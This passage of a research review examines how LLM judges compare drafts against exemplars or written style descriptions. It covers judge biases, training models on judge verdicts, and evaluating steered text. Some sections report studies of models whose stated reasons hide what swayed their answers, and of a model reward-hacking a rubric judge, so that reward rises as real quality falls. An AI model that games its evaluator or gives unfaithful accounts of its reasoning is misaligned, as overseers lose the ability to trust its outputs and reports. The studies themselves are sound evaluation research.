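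These predictions assume that a judge can report an unwritten description accurately. If it can't, its verdicts will look like those of a judge that matches without a description. The editor can't read the judge's criteria in either case, so the difference matters less to her than to someone studying how the model works.

Some systems force a judge to work from a written description. Sawant's judge wrote five questions about an author, then applied them without seeing the author's posts. Lai and colleagues used ExPerT, a framework that breaks a reference and a candidate into short statements about content and style, then measures how well the statements agree. Most judges, however, still see the exemplars when they give a verdict, so even a judge that has written a description can rely on the exemplars instead.

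### Asking for an explanation first

If a judge normally compares texts without putting the comparison into words, making it write an explanation first could change its verdicts. Cho and colleagues came closest to testing this with a style judge. Their prompt tells the judge to comment on eight features (length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction) and on any odd or incoherent text before it answers. The comments made no clear difference to its accuracy.

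The list names features for the judge to examine but doesn't describe them. The entry "sentence structure" could lead the judge to notice the one long sentence in each paragraph, which it would miss if the entry were "short sentences". The list could also draw the judge's attention away from features it omits, such as how often the columnist jokes.

Shi and colleagues' eleven judges agreed with people on an average of 72.3% of pairs with a basic prompt and 71.2% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Agreement was slightly lower with reasoning on four of the five datasets. Each average has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference may be due to chance. These judges also saw no reference and were choosing the better answer, not the one closer to a reference.

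Neither result is strong evidence for or against the verbal-theory hypothesis. A judge with an unwritten description should change few verdicts when it has to explain itself, but so should a judge whose explanation doesn't affect its choice. A sharper test would use pairs that each contain a faithful imitation and a caricature. If the judge chose the caricature more often when it wrote a description first, the description would be the likely cause.

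In a human parallel, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with expert rankings, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler think that people who analyse their reasons concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what matters to them. A judge that lists "short sentences" as a criterion because sentence length is easy to name would be making a similar mistake.

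*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), by Ryan Liu and colleagues, looked for the same effect in language models. In one task, a form of judging by example, a model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether new strings followed them too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. But reasoning didn't hurt the models on every task where it hurts people, and letter strings have exact rules that prose lacks. Neither study shows that explaining first harms a style judge, but both make it plausible that it could.

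### What a judge's reasons leave out

A judge's explanations, the easiest place to look for its criteria, may omit what it learned from its examples. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

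Reasoning models do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar test on judges. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. In each pair, they labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped only the labels. For each judge, they measured how far the swap shifted its choices towards the answer labelled 2025, and how often its stated reason mentioned the dates.

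| Judge | Shift, factual (points) | Mentions dates, factual | Shift, creative (points) | Mentions dates, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

A sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the dates. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same measures, also found that judges preferred recent dates without acknowledging them.

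In the date results for the five judges in the table, every shift was smaller on the creative texts, which doesn't support the claim by Marioriyad and colleagues that creative writing amplifies these biases. But Gemma and Qwen, the only judges that often mentioned the dates, almost stopped doing so when the texts were creative. The editor's drafts are closer to those texts than to factual explanations, so she has more reason to distrust the explanations a judge gives her.

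The test is also limited because Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a choice and a concise reason, apparently in that order, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. A short reason may be true but incomplete. If the judge writes that draft B has the columnist's short sentences, those sentences may have affected its choice even if a label did too.

An explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with misleading labels, such as one attributing a summary to an older, non-LLM program. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content. In cases where the labels didn't change the verdict, all five models still substantially rewrote their explanations.

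The size of that effect is unclear. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 means two explanations have nothing in common and 1 means they are opposites. Two explanations of the same verdict are unlikely to be that far apart, so the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. Either way, if a judge gives different reasons for the same choice, the editor can't rely on those reasons to learn its criteria.

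A researcher can test a judge's stated reason by changing the text. If the stated reason for choosing draft B is its short sentences, she can join some of them with "and" until they are as long as draft A's, then run the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, sentence length didn't decide it.

### Working back from verdicts to criteria

Another way to find a judge's criteria is to infer them from its choices rather than from what it says. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A language model reads pairs of texts with the preferred one marked and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best as a short "constitution". Another model then judges the pairs using only this constitution, and its agreement with the original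 choices measures how well the principles capture those choices.

The principles were most useful when the preferences differed from what the model would have chosen anyway, for example when the researchers had reversed them. On ordinary preferences they added little, because a judge without them already agreed with most of the choices. Raw agreement can therefore make a set of principles look much better than it is. For judging by example, a fairer measure is

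recovery = (*a*_T − *a*₀) / (*a*_E − *a*₀)

Here *a*_T is how often a judge with only the description agrees with the original verdicts, *a*₀ is that rate for a judge with neither description nor exemplars, and *a*_E is how often the original judge agrees with itself on a rerun. If these are 78%, 60% and 90%, the description recovers 18 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 60% of what the exemplars contributed. Nobody seems to have published this percentage for a style judge.

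Even 100% recovery wouldn't prove that the judge used the description. A columnist who writes short sentences probably also uses few conjunctions and commas, so "avoids commas" might predict the verdicts as well as "short sentences" does. To separate the two, the editor needs drafts that have one feature without the other. The caricature and the faithful imitation are such a pair because both fit "short sentences" to some degree, but only the imitation has the right rhythm.

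Bagaria and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a judge's verdicts on rubric items from the wording of the items alone, without the response being graded. The probe did better than chance, which may be because some kinds of item are harder to satisfy than others. Bagaria and colleagues don't claim that the wording caused the verdicts, but their result means that a set of principles could predict many verdicts without reflecting any comparison between the draft and the target.

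Examining a judge's activations might settle more, but there seems to be no published study of them while the judge compares drafts with exemplars. Researchers could train a probe to read a feature, such as the exemplars' average sentence length, from the activations. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the judge has that information. To find out whether the judge uses it, they would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the verdict changes. Finding features that affect verdicts but never appear in the judge's descriptions would be good evidence that the judge does some matching without words.

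### Describing a style well enough to use it

If a judge works from a model's description, the accuracy of that description limits the accuracy of its verdicts. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, tested such descriptions on text whose intended style was known. They compiled 1,010 style features, such as "use antithesis for effect", and combined between one and ten of them in each prompt. Three open models then answered questions in those styles. Ministral 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was given one of the answers and had to describe its style.

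Ministral's descriptions matched the true prompts less well than random prompts from the same collection did on all three measures. Ministral may still have identified some of what the true prompts asked for, because a random prompt already has the right format and vocabulary, which helps it on measures such as word overlap. When Kim and Jurgens told Ministral what format to use, the problem shrank but didn't disappear. The models that wrote the answers may also have ignored some of their instructions, in which case a good description would score lower for leaving out features that the answers didn't have.

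Kim and Jurgens then trained a decoder that writes a description from a style embedding of the text instead of from the text itself. Its descriptions were much closer to the true prompts. Ministral also matched the style of human writing samples more closely when it wrote new text from these descriptions than when it imitated the samples directly. Two other style embeddings, which the decoder hadn't used, gave the same ranking.

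Words can convey much of a style, at least for a small model that is bad at imitation. The embedding contained information about the style that Ministral failed to put into words when it read the text. This is consistent with a judge detecting more than it can describe, but the embedding came from a different model with special training, so the result isn't direct evidence about any judge.

Cho and colleagues tested both examples and descriptions in experiments with writing assistants, using stronger models to do the imitating. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against an earlier personalisation method, with GPT-4o as the judge. The "written instruction" came from an automatic search for the wording that produced the best style match. The "style guide" is a description the model wrote from the examples before imitating them.

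| Model and texts | No help | Written instruction only | Examples | Examples and style guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, students | 9.0 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o, news | 21.0 | 13.5 | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, students | 12.0 | 2.0 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, news | 54.0 | 23.5 | 86.5 | 90.0 |

The written instructions gave reasonable advice, such as to use rhetorical devices and simple sentences, but models wrote worse with them than with no help. Perhaps the models overdid the features they were told about. The prompt with the instructions also asked for the model's thoughts and a particular output format, which may have hurt the writing. Once a model had the examples, adding its own style guide made little difference.

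These tests measure writing in a voice, which is harder than recognising one. A description with too little detail for an imitator may still be enough for a judge to reject draft A, but probably not to choose between two good imitations, because that choice depends on the details.

### When the name of a criterion is enough

A judge given only a label such as "wry" has to supply its meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge gains from a fuller definition by comparing three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a quality score, the second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and explained what each score meant. The table shows the average correlation with human scores on eight datasets.

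| Judge | General quality | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo a definition and score guide along with a criterion's name barely improved its agreement with people, so it evidently relied on its own interpretation of the criterion when given only the name. However, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites a finding that judges often apply their own interpretation even when the prompt gives a different one.

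Murugadoss and colleagues' result suggests what would happen if judges formed verbal theories from exemplars, though the study used no exemplars and so isn't evidence that they do. Suppose a judge reads the eight paragraphs and sums them up as "wry". If the word then brings to mind wry prose in general, the judge will compare the drafts with that general idea. The exemplars will have affected the verdict only through the choice of label, and much of what was particular to this columnist's humour will be lost.

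The rubric helped more in some cases than the average suggests. On two collections of stories that people had scored for qualities such as surprise, the judges' average correlation with those scores rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340 when they received the full rubric instead of just the criterion's name. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that detail helps most with unusual criteria. An odd columnist's style is an unusual criterion, so a one-word summary of it is likely to lose more than one of something like fluency.

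### The case for written criteria

Many researchers would reply that judges form criteria anyway, so it is better to have them in writing. The editor can notice that a written description omits the long sentence and add it, but she can't correct a description she never sees. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a judge and its rubric together as a measuring instrument. Changing the rubric changes what the instrument measures, so people can test and improve the rubric like any other specification.

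Some evidence suggests that explicit criteria can also improve verdicts. Feng and colleagues' judge agreed with people less often without its rubric. In Shi and colleagues' study, judges that wrote their own reference answer agreed with people on 73.3% of pairs. Judges that also listed their own criteria before comparing the answers reached 74.6%, with small gains on all five datasets. However, they drew these criteria from the request instead of from exemplars.

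Cho and colleagues' method is perhaps the best evidence that written explanations can add something to examples of style. Their writing assistant imitates an author, explains how its attempt differs from the author's real text, and keeps both in its prompt for the next try. With GPT-4o, the full method beat the author's real text in 31.0% of comparisons. Without the explanations this fell to 23.5%, and with only the author's texts as examples it was 21.0%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 54.5%, 46.0% and 43.5%. Explanations written by the other model worked just as well, so their value doesn't depend on a model recognising its own phrasing.

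Unlike a description such as "wry, short sentences", each of these explanations identifies a specific difference between two texts, such as a formal closing where the author is casual, and the texts stay in the prompt. A general style guide brought no consistent benefit. Written explanations may be most helpful when they direct the judge's attention to the examples, and most harmful when they are used instead of the examples.

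Tapwal and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They padded one of two summaries, or made its tone more confident, and measured how far the judges' choices shifted towards it. Their ordinary prompt asked which summary was better. A second prompt named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as the criteria. A third made the judge collect quotations for each criterion, then score the summaries using only those quotations.

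| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary | Shift towards the confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 to 11 points | 4 to 11 points |
| Named criteria | 9 to 14 points | 8 to 14 points |
| Quotations first | 0 to 2 points | 0 to 2 points |

Naming the criteria made the judges easier to sway, perhaps because a word such as "completeness" could justify rewarding padding. Collecting quotations nearly removed this effect.

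Part of that success may come from how often the judges declared ties. On pairs with the same content, judges that collected quotations called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, whereas judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A judge that usually declares a tie makes few choices that could shift. A tie is correct when the summaries are equal, but it might not help an editor with two drafts that differ slightly. The judges were small models, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

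Written criteria can also make judges agree for the wrong reason. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) collected 105,600 evaluations of writing by 32 models, using three leading models as judges. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.989, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of only 0.72. An estimated 62% of the agreement came from the shared structure of the rubric. The paper recommends rubrics that contain expert knowledge of the task, which it found shifted the judges towards substance. Judges that share the description "wry, short sentences" could likewise agree in preferring the caricature.

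A writer or model that knows the criteria can also aim for them. *PReMISE* warns that a rubric that predicts people's preferences on ordinary responses may still pass responses that exploit its wording. The caricature meets the "short sentences" criterion in this way, although it wasn't written to exploit it.

The editor can use both exemplars and a written description by having one judge compare the drafts with the eight paragraphs and another compare them with a description of those paragraphs. She can then read the pairs on which the judges disagree. If the judge with the description keeps picking caricatures, she will see what the description lacks. If it keeps picking the better imitation, the judge with the exemplars has probably missed something that the description made clear.

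## Outcomes when verdicts train or correct a model

In the tests so far, the editor lost one draft for each wrong verdict. If she uses the verdicts to train the model that writes the drafts, the model learns from every verdict, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a consistent preference in the judge shifts the model in the same direction every time.

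Suppose a judge scores each draft as

*s* = *q* + 0.3 × *f*

where *q* is how well the draft matches the columnist and *f* is how polished it is. Assume that the two vary independently between drafts, each with a standard deviation of 1. When this judge compares two drafts, it picks the better match 91% of the time, so it would do very well in an accuracy test. When it picks the best of five, the winner is on average 1.11 standard deviations above the mean for match and 0.33 above it for polish.

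Suppose the editor trains the model until its average draft is like those winners, and repeats this ten times. If the drafts stay equally varied, the average draft will end up more polished than all but about one in 2,400 of the original drafts. Once the drafts read like the columnist's writing, the match can't improve any further, but the judge will keep rewarding polish.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

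Shi and colleagues found that small judges agreed with people more when given references, and then used the same RefEval prompt to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from 2024, wrote a reference answer for each of about 60,000 instructions, at a total cost of about $40.
2. Each small model learned to reproduce these references through ordinary supervised training.
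3. The trained model then wrote five new answers to each instruction.
4. The same model acted as the judge. With the reference in its prompt, it compared every pair of the five answers, which took ten comparisons, and each answer's average result became its score.
5. The model trained again, this time on the best and worst of the five.

The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

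loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(*y*₊) / *p*₀(*y*₊) ) − log( *p*(*y*₋) / *p*₀(*y*₋) ) ] )

Here *y*₊ is the best answer and *y*₋ the worst, *p* is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this step. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the best answer becomes more likely relative to the worst.

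Shi and colleagues count 600,000 comparisons in total, which implies that the judge compared each pair in only one order. Any position bias therefore affected the scores.

The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval, with scores corrected for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, which has more coding and maths. Both benchmarks compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
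|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these steps | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Supervised training on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, scored by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, scored by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, scored by ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

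The judge with a reference did about as well as ArmoRM, a reward model that had to be trained on separate preference data. But most of the improvement came from the earlier steps. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 28.9 points from supervised training, 13.6 from DPO with no reference in the judge's prompt, and 5.6 more when the prompt included one. Qwen's extra 2.3 points on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error.

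The judge without a reference also had an advantage because it had already trained on the same references. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of showing a judge a text it has trained on. A judge that had not trained on the references might gain more from being shown them.

ROUGE and BERTScore both use the reference, but they led to weaker models than the RefEval judge and even the judge without a reference. Much of RefEval's lead over them must therefore come from something other than its use of the reference.

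### References from a weaker model

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o mini. DPO with the reference-free judge scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval and 41.7 on Arena-Hard, and giving the judge references raised the scores to 44.4 and 58.3. Compared with the gains from DeepSeek-V3's references, the gain on AlpacaEval shrank to 1.8 points, as one might expect with weaker references, but the gain on Arena-Hard more than tripled to 16.6. It's hard to see why weaker references would help that much more, so the Arena-Hard result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

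Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the benchmarks' instructions by type. Seeing the reference helped both models substantially on coding and maths. On creative tasks, which are closest to the editor's, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well is harder on open-ended tasks and requires a model with more training.

GPT-4 Turbo scored the AlpacaEval answers and GPT-4o the Arena-Hard answers, so a bias that these models share with the training judge would look like an improvement. Training with the reference-based judge also moves the model towards DeepSeek-V3's way of answering, and DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 and 94.9 on the two benchmarks. If the scoring models favour a superficial feature of its answers, such as layout, a model that learned to copy that feature would score higher too. Shi and colleagues report no human ratings of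 the trained models.

### Feedback from a judge that can't see the requirements

Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether answers meet constraints such as a required format or keyword. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B answered the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported faults in each answer, and the model that wrote the answer then revised it.

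One version of the judge saw only the answer, not the request. After the models acted on its reports, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same test on HaluEval's factual questions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The uninformed judge lacked the background knowledge for HaluEval and the problem itself for GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of constraints satisfied or answers correct.

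| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Uninformed judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Only "revise" | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Perfect report from the checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 in response to the uninformed judge's reports. When only asked to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken constraints as violated. Its reports didn't mention the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else.

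Hiding the whole request is an extreme test, so Kumar and colleagues also showed the judge the request with only the constraints removed. In a sample of 300 answers, acting on this judge's reports still lowered the share of constraints satisfied by 8.0 points. Repeated feedback from the judge that saw only the answers did more harm, lowering the share on the same 300 from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

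A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also lowered scores on IFEval and HaluEval when uninformed, and probably on GSM8K. When informed, it raised scores on all three, including a gain of 15.7 points on HaluEval, where the informed Gemini judge had made little difference. The harm from missing information seems to be more general than the benefit from having it.

### A judge that misreads the columnist

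A judge given all eight of the columnist's paragraphs can still misinterpret them. If its feedback marks the missing pronouns in draft B as mistakes to correct, the model will add pronouns and may also smooth out neighbouring sentences that the judge never mentioned. If the judge makes the same error in the next round, the draft will move further from the columnist's style.

A judge may do less harm by missing a feature than by mistaking it for a fault. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge shown a random 63% of the constraints improved results by 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.8 points from a judge shown all of them. By analogy, a judge that notices the short sentences but misses the occasional long one could still give useful feedback, as long as it doesn't treat the long one as a fault.

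The editor can reduce the damage by acting on fewer complaints. When the models acted only on the uninformed judge's most severe complaint, the loss on IFEval fell from 10.1 points to 3.8. She should also compare the result with a draft that the model revised without feedback. That comparison doesn't show whether revising is safe, because a bare request to revise broke 69 of 265 correct solutions on GSM8K. A model that revises a clipped paragraph without feedback might likewise turn it into ordinary prose, though these experiments didn't test style.

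### References and rubrics as rewards

Several research groups have used a judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. In the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question and the judge scores each. The model then becomes more likely to give answers with a positive advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

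In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote all its answers before DPO began. With GRPO, a model keeps writing new answers during training, so the judge increasingly scores answers that its earlier verdicts have shaped.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested it on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics written by physicians.

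| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a person | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference added 7.8 points. Converting the reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points, even though the judge then saw only the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed judging with the reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points. The test may also favour rubrics, because it uses rubrics to score answers.

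Gunjal and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. Models trained with a rubric scored 25.0% to 27.9%, depending on the judge, and models trained with neither a rubric nor a reference scored 22.0% to 25.4%. The two ranges are almost equally wide, although Gunjal and colleagues say rubrics make results more consistent across judges. The rubric helped a 7B judge most, raising the trained model's score by 4.7 points.

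Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, compared four kinds of reward more directly. They trained Qwen3 4B with each on the same synthetic questions, always using Qwen3 32B as the judge.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Similarity to a reference | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| One rubric for all questions | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
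| A rubric for each question | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

The reference has the lowest average, but nearly all of its deficit against question-specific rubrics comes from IFEval. Without that benchmark, the reference averages 52.2 and the rubrics 52.3. On HealthBench, the reference scored 8.7 points higher than the rubrics, the reverse of Gunjal and colleagues' result. The two studies used different judges, training questions and reference prompts, so neither establishes which kind of reward is better for health questions.

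The collapse on IFEval suggests that similarity can be a poor reward. Li and colleagues attribute it to IFEval's exact format and length requirements, which a model doesn't learn to meet by being rewarded for similarity to one answer. But supervised training on the same reference answers gave a score of 46.4, so the references themselves don't explain the collapse. It must have more to do with how the judge rewarded similarity to them. On WritingBench, the benchmark closest to the editor's task, the four methods were within about two points of each other, with the reference last.

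### How a judge's errors grow

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a model learns to exploit its judge. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with rubrics, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the rubric items that the judge had newly marked as satisfied.

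Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly passed about 10% of all medical rubric items. During training, the share of newly passed items that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o mini also reached its highest HealthBench score partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain while its reward kept rising. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as their judge, so their scores may partly depend on when they stopped training.

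A stronger judge didn't solve every problem. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content and didn't cover other failures. A judge that reduces the columnist's paragraphs to "wry, short sentences" could similarly train a model to caricature the columnist's style.

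The choice of judge also mattered in a third paper, *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), in which Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with each of five judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. They got better results than with any single judge when they gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

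*Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller training run with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, in which the average reward rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined with further training. A check with GPT-5.4 mini changed both the judge and the sampled answers, so it couldn't establish how much the gain depended on the original judge.

There seems to be no study like Mahmoud and colleagues' for a judge that works from exemplars. Such a judge may be easier to exploit because it reuses the same examples. Shi and colleagues had a different reference for every instruction, so no single phrase could win every comparison. The editor would use the same eight paragraphs each time, so a model could earn high scores by putting the columnist's favourite phrases into every draft. She could check the drafts for copied phrases and have people compare them with other paragraphs by the columnist that she kept out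 of training.

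## A worked audit of a judge for steered outputs

Most studies of steering give the judge a written description of the target and no examples of it. Many use a scoring method from 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered two small Google models towards 500 concepts, such as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". GPT-4o mini then rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

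overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer scores 1.5 if it barely mentions the concept and 0 if it leaves the concept out.

The judge rated each quality with a separate prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked for a single rating of all the qualities together, the judge usually failed to penalize a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. A judge makes the same mistake when it chooses the better draft over the one that sounds like the columnist. Wu and colleagues added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with incoherent fragments about the concept and the request.

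Later studies kept this method but changed the judge. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses GPT-4o, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses Qwen 2.5 32B. *MAxBench* (2026) uses Qwen 3.6 27B and adds a score for diversity, without which a model steered towards animals could earn full marks by writing about cats every time.

*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that steering studies typically rely on a single judge, sometimes from the model family that supplied their data, and that nobody has adequately measured how reliable such judges are on steered text. Existing checks mostly involve targets that are easy to describe. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with human labels on whether a model had refused a request for 248 of 250 answers. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis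 for Language Model Steering* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B agreed with one annotator on 94% of labels for steered outputs. The annotator followed the judge's definitions, so this doesn't test whether the definitions were good.

A poor description can make successful steering look like failure. AxBench takes its concepts from automated descriptions of the features in a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of components. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions often cover particular words and miss broader ideas, which partly explains why steering with the features scored badly. Steering with a feature might produce exactly the kind of writing that activates it, but the text would still get 0 if the description was wrong. Showing the judge passages that activate the feature would avoid relying on the description.

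### Steering towards a person's style

Judging by example is more common when the target is a person's style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had two small models rewrite texts in another author's style. Their method, A3S, takes a sample of that author's writing and has the model rewrite it with the opposite tone, perspective, structure or use of figurative language. The differences in activations between the sample and these rewrites give the steering directions.

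GPT-4.1 compared the steered outputs with those of TinyStyler, an earlier system trained for style transfer. The judge received a reference text and two candidates, and had to choose the candidate more likely to be by the same author or reply "BOTH". Its instructions were to consider sentence structure, organisation, tone and rhetorical habits, and to ignore topic. These are the results with Qwen3 4B as the steered model, excluding ties.

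| Texts | GPT-4.1 preferred A3S | Length of A3S output | Length of TinyStyler output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 71.2% | 1.26 | 4.40 |
| Tweets | 80.8% | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| Long-form writing | 93.9% | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The lengths are multiples of the source text's length. A preference for long text can't explain all three results, because A3S had the shorter outputs in the first two rows. But the judge may have penalised TinyStyler for rambling in short texts and for cutting long texts to a third of their length.

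People also preferred A3S on the Reddit comments, in 61.6% of judgments that weren't ties. They judged only 70 of the shortest cases, so this figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's. It also doesn't show that people agreed with GPT-4.1 about particular texts. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would still match in about 55% of cases, because both favour A3S overall.

Tran and colleagues don't report an exemplar swap, though their data would make one easy. Their Reddit test combines 240 source texts with each of 15 target authors. GPT-4.1 could compare the same two outputs again, using a different target author's writing as the reference. If it still preferred A3S about 71% of the time, most of that preference would not depend on which author A3S was imitating.

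### What steering does to a text

In its simplest form, steering changes a model's activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering direction and α is the strength. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses this formula for personal style. *SteerX* (2025) describes one way to find *v*, which is to average the difference in activations between a user's own responses and responses that don't reflect any particular user.

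If α is too small, the output hardly changes, and if it is too large, the text may repeat itself, drift off the request or become garbled. One output printed by Tran and colleagues begins "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!", where the source has "Verratti is practically untouchable". The capitals are a good match for the target author, who sometimes uses them, but the steering also garbled the word "untouchable".

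Measures of style may not detect the damage. Tran and colleagues varied α on a development set of Reddit comments. They used two style embeddings, LUAR and StyleCAV, to measure how close the output was to the target author, and also measured how close its meaning was to the source.

| α | LUAR | StyleCAV | Similarity in meaning to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
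| 0.7 | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.311 | 0.296 |

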